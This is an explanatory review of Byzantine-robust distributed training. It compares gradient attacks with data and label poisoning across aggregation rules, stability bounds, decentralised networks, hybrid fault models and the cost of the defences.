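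The theorem assumes that the users' cost functions are convex, the step size is constant, and the attacker's messages converge to a fixed value, which excludes an attacker who keeps changing tactics. It also assumes that the system can recover any user's model if that user supplies enough data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that this last condition holds for linear and logistic regression. The condition generally fails for deep neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so there is no single model to recover. The theorem can still apply to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, if the attacker can generate inputs with a chosen internal representation.

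Boudou and colleagues object that the result covers only ordinary distributed training, without a robust aggregation rule. One bad message can move a plain sum anywhere, so the theorem compares two attackers on a system with almost no defense against either. Their objection is slightly too broad, since the theorem also covers a system that uses the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of its square. That change limits the length of each user's message to λ, and it stopped the gradient attack in the MNIST test. But the theorem does not cover a server that uses the trimmed mean or Krum.

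### Poisoned images and neural networks

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried the same conversion on neural networks, where the theorem does not apply. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most gradients do not correspond to any image. They therefore computed the gradient an attacker would like to send, then adjusted the pixels of the poisoned images until the images produced a similar gradient, keeping every pixel a valid colour. The attacker knew the current model and made new images at every training step.

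The table compares the two forms of the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Server | Share of attackers or poisoned images | Accuracy when the attacker sends gradients | Effect when the attacker sends images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1% | 10.2% | training diverged in three of four runs |
| MultiKrum, built for 10% | 5% | 15.0% | drastic loss of accuracy |
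| Plain average with Adam | 20% | 10.2% | best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1% |

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam, a common training method, rescales each update, which keeps training from diverging abruptly. The poisoned images still slowed training, and the model needed 22 passes through the data instead of four to reach its best accuracy. Robust aggregation did not reliably stop the images. MultiKrum kept about 91% of them when they made up 5% of the batch. Two other attacks ruined the model under the plain average when the attacker sent gradients directly, but barely slowed training when the attacker sent images.

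So poisoned data can ruin a neural network, but less reliably than arbitrary gradients can. This attacker is also much more capable than a low-resolution camera, which does not adapt its images to the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered such an attacker implausible on phones, because anyone able to read the current model from a phone could also send arbitrary updates from it. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) restricts the attacker further, to changing only labels, and only a limited fraction of them in each batch. The attacker chooses the changes again in every round so that the resulting gradient points away from the honest one. The attacked model is softmax regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss function.

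### Similar training error under both threats

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares Byzantine workers with data poisoning when the server uses a robust rule. It concludes that protection against Byzantine workers is not "an overkill" even if the real danger is bad data.

They measure error by how far the honest workers' average cost remains above its minimum. If f of the n workers have poisoned data, no training method of the usual kind can guarantee an error below the order of

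(f/n) · ζ²/μ.

Here ζ² limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also proved that the trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of this order even if the f workers are Byzantine. Designing for the worst case therefore weakens the guarantee against bad data by at most a constant factor.

The lower limit comes from the same ambiguity that set the floor for κ*, except that here every message is a correct gradient, so poisoned data is enough to create the ambiguity. Each of seven workers holds one data value d and has the cost ½(x − d)², where x is the parameter. Five workers hold 0 and two hold 1, and the server cannot tell which two are faulty, so the best parameter may be 0 or 0.4. Any parameter the server chooses is at least 0.2 from the best one in one of the two cases, so its excess cost there is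 at least 0.02.

Bounds of the same order can still be far apart. For seven workers and f = 2, the example gives a lower bound of about 0.08 · ζ²/μ, while the upper bound for Byzantine workers is 30 · ζ²/μ after long training. The gap is this large partly because the proof uses Allouah and colleagues' coefficient of 6.67 for the trimmed mean, which is ten times the true value. Both bounds grow in the same way with f and ζ, but that does not prove that the two threats do equal harm in any particular system.

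The result also assumes that every point where the gradient is zero is a true minimum, and that honest workers draw fresh data in every round. Neural networks may not meet these assumptions. Training also takes a similar number of rounds under both threats, provided the cost function does not curve much more sharply in some directions than in others.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered bad data spread across all the workers. If b of every worker's m examples are bad, the error grows by an amount of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variation among one worker's own examples. If 10% of all the data are bad and workers' data differ greatly from one another, the damage is greater when the bad data all belong to 10% of the workers than when they are spread evenly. Feng and colleagues had also found that bad data did the most harm when concentrated, in systems that merge results only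 once.

### How far one training example can move the result

Training error measures how well a model fits the data it learned from, but the model's users care about how it does on new data. If each honest worker reuses a fixed data set, the model can do better on that data than on new data. The difference is the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine workers can increase this error more than poisoned data can.

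Uniform stability measures how much a trained model depends on any single example. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if, with the same set of faulty workers, replacing any one example held by an honest worker changes the model's expected loss by at most ε on every possible data point. The average generalisation error is then at most ε. If changing one example among thousands can greatly change the model, good results on the training data are weak evidence of good results elsewhere.

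Their server uses a rule called SMEA, which picks the n − f messages that are closest together and averages them. More precisely, it picks the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Suppose the costs are convex, no gradient is longer than C, each honest worker has m examples, and training lasts T rounds with a step size of γ. With f poisoned workers, Boudou and colleagues proved that

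ε ≤ 2γC²T · ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ).

The term with m is the direct effect of the changed example, and f/(n − f) is the instability that poisoning adds. They also proved that this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. If the f workers are instead Byzantine and make up at least a third of the total, the added instability is at least on the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). For 15 workers, the two terms compare as follows.

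| Faulty workers f | Poisoned data: f/(n − f) | Byzantine: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The ratios are only a rough guide, because the bounds leave out constant factors. When nearly half the workers are faulty, the ratio grows with the number of workers. With 50 of 101 workers faulty, it is about 7.

Poisoned data alone can make the result sensitive to a single training example. In an example with f = 1, three workers send 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns about 0.5. If the first worker has ten examples and changing one of them makes it send −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the output is −0.55, which reverses the update. But such a change can replace at most f of the selected messages, and none of them can be larger than C.

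### The two extra powers

Byzantine workers can do more than poisoned data can because their messages need not be gradients of any data, and because they can react to what they see. An example with seven workers and f = 3 shows both. Each data point is a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is that number times the parameter, so its gradient always lies in that range. The four honest workers send 1, 1, −1 and −1, which average 0.

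If three poisoned workers each sent 1, SMEA would return 1 because several messages would be identical. Three Byzantine workers could instead each send 2.15, which no data could produce. The closest four messages would then be those three and one honest 1, so SMEA would return their average, 1.86.

The Byzantine workers can also agree on a trigger. They send 2.15 if the first honest worker sends 1, and −2.15 if it sends anything less. If one of that worker's ten examples changes from 1 to 0, the worker sends 0.9 and the output flips from 1.86 to −1.86. After 100 rounds with a step size of 0.1, the parameter has moved by −18.6 in one run and by +18.6 in the other, a difference of about 37, even though only one of the honest workers' 40 examples is different. Poisoned workers must choose their data before training begins, so they cannot use such a trigger, and the proof shows that the difference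 they can cause here is at most 15.5.

An arbitrary adversary's extra powers make little difference to the bounds on training error, which depend on how far the server's update is from the honest average in a single run. Well-chosen bad data can already push the update as far from that average, up to a constant factor. The extra powers matter more for stability, which depends on comparing two runs, because poisoned gradients change smoothly with the model and the poisoned data stay fixed.

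A defective chip can return a number that no data would produce, but it does not monitor the other workers for a trigger. The proof by Boudou and colleagues uses an adversary that does both, so it does not show how much instability an ordinary hardware fault adds.

### Fifteen workers, and the case that remains open

Boudou and colleagues also constructed a case in which the generalisation error is exactly the stability divided by 4(n − f), so a gap in stability is also a gap in performance on new data. They simulated it with 15 workers, one parameter, one example per honest worker and five rounds of training, for f from 1 to 7. With the worst poisoned data, the predicted error rises from about 0.03 at f = 1 to 0.31 at f = 7, and the simulation matched it closely. The Byzantine workers read one honest worker's first message and, depending on its sign, sent either the largest or the smallest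 value that SMEA would still select. This attack caused a substantially larger error than the poisoned data at every value of f.

The simulation used data designed to bring out the worst case, so it does not show what happens in ordinary training. In earlier experiments, image classifiers were less accurate under Byzantine attacks than under simple data poisoning, such as flipped labels. That gap might have existed only because researchers had not yet found the strongest poisoning attacks. The proof shows that, in at least some cases, a gap would remain with even the strongest ones.

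For f below n/3, Boudou and colleagues have not proved that Byzantine workers do more than a constant factor more harm than poisoned data. Suppose three of 15 workers are Byzantine and the 12 honest ones split evenly between 1 and −1. SMEA selects 12 messages, so at least three must come from each honest side. The Byzantine workers then have to send values closer to the honest ones, or SMEA will discard their messages.

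They conjecture that the added instability in this range is of the order of f/(n − 2f), which is less than twice the f/(n − f) for poisoned data. They have proved only that it is at most of the order of √(f/(n − f)). With one faulty worker out of 15, and ignoring constants, poisoned data add 0.07 and Byzantine faults add between 0.08 and 0.27. This open range matters most in practice, because few operators expect a third of their machines to fail at once.

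Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to take away the arbitrary adversary's extra powers. With these cryptographic methods, a worker could prove that it computed its gradient correctly from a data set it had committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A worker that passed this check could do no worse than poison its data, and a worker whose chip miscalculated a gradient would fail it. Boudou and colleagues did not build such a system, and the server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because a correct computation on bad data would pass.

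## Is a defence built for the worst case the best one against mild faults?

The inclusion argument shows that a worst-case guarantee still holds when faults are mild, but the method with that guarantee is not necessarily the best choice for those faults. A method that would collapse under attack can have a smaller error when the faults are limited.

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the plain average can beat well-known robust rules against label poisoning if the workers' data differ enough. Label poisoning is a kind of data poisoning in which only the labels are wrong, as when a hacker marks spam as "not spam".

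### A limit on how far a bad message can go

In an example with seven workers and f = 1, five honest workers send 0 and a sixth, which has unusual data, sends 6, so the honest average is 1. The seventh worker has wrong labels. If these cannot push its gradient more than 5 away from that average, it sends a value between −4 and 6.

| The seventh worker sends | Plain average | Error | Trimmed mean | Error |
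|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| −1,000 (beyond the limit) | −142 | 143 | 0 | 1 |

Within the limit, the plain average is off by at most 0.71, but the trimmed mean can be off by 1. When the poisoned worker sends −4, the trimmed mean also discards the sixth worker's honest 6. The resulting error of 1 is the largest that the trimmed mean's worst-case guarantee allows for these honest values.

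The plain average does well because its error depends only on the share of poisoned workers and how far the average of their gradients is from the honest average. Let δ be that share, h the honest average and p the average of the poisoned gradients. The average of all the gradients is (1 − δ)h + δp, which differs from h by δ(p − h). If every poisoned gradient is within a distance A of h, the error is at most δA, which is 5/7 here.

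The key assumption is that A exists. This fails for Byzantine workers, but Peng and colleagues prove that it holds for label poisoning in softmax regression. For each class, the gradient on an image is the image multiplied by a factor, which is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an image labelled as the first class has factors of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Changing the label to the third class makes them 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Every factor stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label, so the gradient is never longer than twice the length of the image.

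### Comparing the error bounds

How the rules compare depends on A and on ξ, the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove that after long training, the squared gradient is at most on the order of δ²A² for the plain average and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, where ρ measures how closely the rule follows the honest average.

If each worker holds images of only one class, A and ξ are of the same order. With nine honest workers and ten classes, the proofs still allow A to be about eight times ξ, but the measured values of A and ξ were close. The table gives the error orders for this case and their values at ξ = 1, without constant factors.

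| Aggregation rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | δξ² | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound for any method | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |

FABA repeatedly discards the gradient farthest from the average of those that remain. The lower bound applies to every method that cannot tell which workers are poisoned, and in general it is of order δ² · min(A², ξ²). It follows from the same kind of ambiguity as the earlier lower bounds, but here both explanations must keep the poisoned gradients within A.

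The plain average matches the lower bound for any share of poisoned workers, while the bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as the share approaches a half, and the bound for FABA does so as it approaches a third. With 10% poisoned workers, however, the orders for the plain average and the trimmed mean are nearly equal, so the omitted constants matter to the comparison.

The exact coefficient of the trimmed mean, f/(n − 2f), gives a sharper comparison for a single round. With ten workers, one of them poisoned, the squared error is at most ξ²/8 for the trimmed mean and A²/100 for the plain average, so the plain average has the smaller bound when A is less than about 3.5ξ.

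When workers have similar data, ξ shrinks, but A may not. Suppose the six honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the poisoned one again sends −4. The plain average is 0.29, as before, but the trimmed mean is 0.96, close to the honest workers' average of 1.0.

### Ten workers, one with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which had poisoned labels. In one attack the worker changed each label b to 9 − b, so a 2 became a 7. In another it gave each image the label with the lowest probability under the current model. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

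When each worker held only one class, every rule lost accuracy compared with training without an attack. The plain average lost the least, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. The plain average generally remained the most accurate when two or three of the ten workers were poisoned.

The result was the opposite for softmax regression when all workers had the same kind of data. The robust rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, and the plain average was clearly worse. For the neural networks, nearly all the rules did well on such data.

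A further experiment varied how much the data differed and how many labels the poisoned worker flipped. The table gives some of the accuracies for the small network on MNIST. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| Workers' data | Labels flipped | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
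| Nearly alike | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Quite different | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Very different | 60% | 93.6% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Very different | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The plain average beat the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations that Peng and colleagues tried. But two other robust rules, FABA and LFighter, were 11 points better than the plain average when the workers had quite different data and all of the poisoned worker's labels were flipped, presumably because they could still pick out that worker.

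Peng and colleagues recommend the plain average when the data differ enough, or when the disturbance from poisoned labels is comparable to the differences between honest gradients. An operator may find the second condition hard to check, because measuring the disturbance requires knowing which workers are poisoned.

### Why the inclusion argument survives

The inclusion argument is about how one rule handles different faults, so it does not conflict with Peng and colleagues' result, which comes from comparing rules under a single mild fault.

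In the first example, the trimmed mean's error never exceeds 1, whether the seventh worker sends −4 or −1,000. The plain average's error is at most 0.71 within the limit but has no bound outside it. An operator who picks the plain average is therefore assuming that nothing worse than bad labels will happen, and a single defective chip could make that assumption false.

A server can also impose a limit by shortening any message longer than C to length C, as norm bounding does. If all honest gradients are shorter than C, no shortened message can be more than 2C from the honest average, so the plain average is off by at most 2δC whatever the faulty workers send. With C = 6, the message −1,000 becomes −6 and the average is 0, which is as good as the trimmed mean's result. However, this bound does not shrink when honest workers agree more closely, so it is weak for workers with similar data.

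Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that Byzantine protection is not excessive even if the only danger is bad data. They let a poisoned worker's data be anything, so their setting has no limit A, and their apparent disagreement with Peng and colleagues may come from that difference.

### Networks without a server

Some systems have no server. Each machine trains its own copy of the model and then combines it with its neighbours' copies. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to such networks in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

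Each machine takes a weighted average of models. The weights it applies add up to 1, and so do the weights given to its own model across the network. This averaging leaves the models' overall average unchanged, so the error depends on δ, the share of poisoned machines in the whole network, and not on which machines are connected to each other.

A robust rule uses only information from a machine's own neighbourhood, so its error depends on δ_max, the largest share of poisoned machines in any honest machine's neighbourhood. When A and ξ are of the same order, the errors are of order δ²ξ² for the weighted average and δ_max²ξ² for the best rule in a class that includes the trimmed mean and FABA.

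For example, nine honest machines might form a row, with one poisoned machine linked to all of them. A machine at either end of the row combines its own model, its neighbour's and the poisoned one. Here δ_max is 1/3 and δ is 1/10, so δ_max² is about 11 times δ².

The difference is larger if the poisoned machine sits in the middle of a line, where the honest machines on either side can reach each other only through it. A robust rule may ignore the poisoned machine's model and cut the network in two. The weighted average keeps the two sides connected, because a machine with wrong labels still passes on what it learned from its neighbours, which a Byzantine machine might not do.

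Peng and colleagues tested ten machines on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. When each machine held different classes, the weighted average was the most accurate in both networks. When the data were spread evenly, some robust rules did better than the weighted average in the network with a row of nine machines.

### Counting crashes separately

Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Walter and Suri's *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems* lists how many machines a system needs to tolerate f faults of each type.

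| Type of fault | Machines needed | Faults that six machines tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices it, such as a missing message | f + 1 | 5 |
| Everyone receives the same wrong value | 2f + 1 | 2 |
| Byzantine: receivers may get different values | 3f + 1 | 1 |

Walter and Suri cite anecdotal evidence that noticeable faults are the most common and Byzantine faults the rarest. Treating every fault as Byzantine therefore uses many machines to guard against a few unusual failures. Lincoln and Rushby point out that under the classical analysis, a fifth and sixth processor add nothing to the protection that four provide. The extra processors also make the system less reliable, for the reason Powell gave.

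In 1988 Thambidurai and Park proposed a hybrid fault model, which counts each type of fault separately. In the corrected version by Lincoln and Rushby, the working processors reach agreement if

n > 2a + 2s + c + m, with m ≥ a,

where a is the number of Byzantine faults, s the number of faulty processors that send everyone the same wrong value, c the number whose faults everyone notices, and m the number of rounds in which processors relay what they have heard. With six processors and m = 1, the system can tolerate one Byzantine fault and two crashes at once, because 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5. It can also tolerate two processors that send the same wrong value to everyone. A separate proof shows that if all the faults are crashes, it can tolerate five.

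The model still allows for arbitrary faults, so an unforeseen failure does not necessarily defeat a defence built on it. But a crash counts as mild only if it looks the same to every processor, so a processor that crashes after sending half its messages counts as Byzantine.

Hybrid methods are also harder to get right. In Thambidurai and Park's original algorithm, a processor that received nothing recorded an error, reported it to the others, and ignored all errors when it took the majority vote. Suppose the sender has crashed and one receiver is Byzantine. Every good receiver reports an error, and the Byzantine one sends each of them a different ordinary value. Each good receiver ignores the errors and adopts the value the Byzantine one sent it, so the good receivers disagree, however many receivers there are.

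Lincoln and Rushby fixed this by distinguishing "I received nothing" from "another processor reports that it received nothing", and counting the reports as votes. They had earlier written convincing proofs for repairs that turned out to be wrong, and they found a correct algorithm only by having a computer check the proof.

The same idea can help a training server, which detects when a gradient is missing. When there are no Byzantine faults, Walter and Suri's formula requires 2s + c + 1 machines to tolerate s that send wrong numbers and c that crash, so seven workers are enough for two of each. Suppose the three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two faulty ones send −1,000,000. If the server replaces the two missing gradients with zeros, the median of the seven values is 0. If it leaves them out, the median of the remaining five is 0.9. The server has then tolerated four faulty workers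 out of seven, which would be impossible if all four were Byzantine.

### What protection costs when nothing is wrong

Training systems usually handle crashes without an aggregation rule, by saving the training state and restoring it after a failure. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) measured the overhead of doing this on eight GPUs. With ordinary all-reduce training, regular saves to disk added 0.5% to the running time. Copying the state to another worker's memory allowed recovery in about 17 milliseconds, but its overhead ranged from 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the GPUs divided the work. These methods assume that the surviving workers compute correctly, so they do not protect against wrong gradients.

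Robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even when no worker is faulty. In the runs without flipped labels in Peng and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the trimmed mean reached 94.3% accuracy and the plain average 94.4% when the workers' data were nearly alike. When the data were very different, the plain average reached 94.6%, centered clipping 91.6%, FABA and LFighter 86.8% each, and the trimmed mean only 80.1%. As in the example of the two hospitals, the trimmed mean discarded honest workers' unusual values. An operator who can shuffle the data between workers can largely avoid this loss of accuracy, but federated learning does not allow shuffling.

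Protection can also slow training. The ByzSGD system guards against Byzantine servers as well as workers, and its overhead gives a historical upper range. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compared it with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. With no faulty machines, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. ByzSGD's throughput overhead was 24–176% when messages arrived within a known time and 28–220% when delays had no limit.

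Much of this overhead comes from having several servers, because every worker sends its gradient to all of them. ByzSGD's aggregation rule also searches for the group of n − f gradients that lie closest together. With 20 workers and f = 8, there are 125,970 possible groups. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this search matters little because communication takes most of the time.

Newer measurements suggest that robust aggregation with a single server can require little computation. *FL-OA* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 test with 30 devices per round, in which the aggregation step took about as long for all the robust methods as for the plain average. Checking the updates for signs of an attack took additional time, more for Krum than for the paper's own method.

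Defences that compare updates can need much more communication when the updates are encrypted, because nobody is allowed to read them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) reports the amount for a small model with 100,000 parameters and two servers. With 200 clients, Krum needed more than 26 gigabytes because it compares all 19,900 pairs of updates. A simple limit on the length of each update needed 0.005 gigabytes, regardless of the number of clients.
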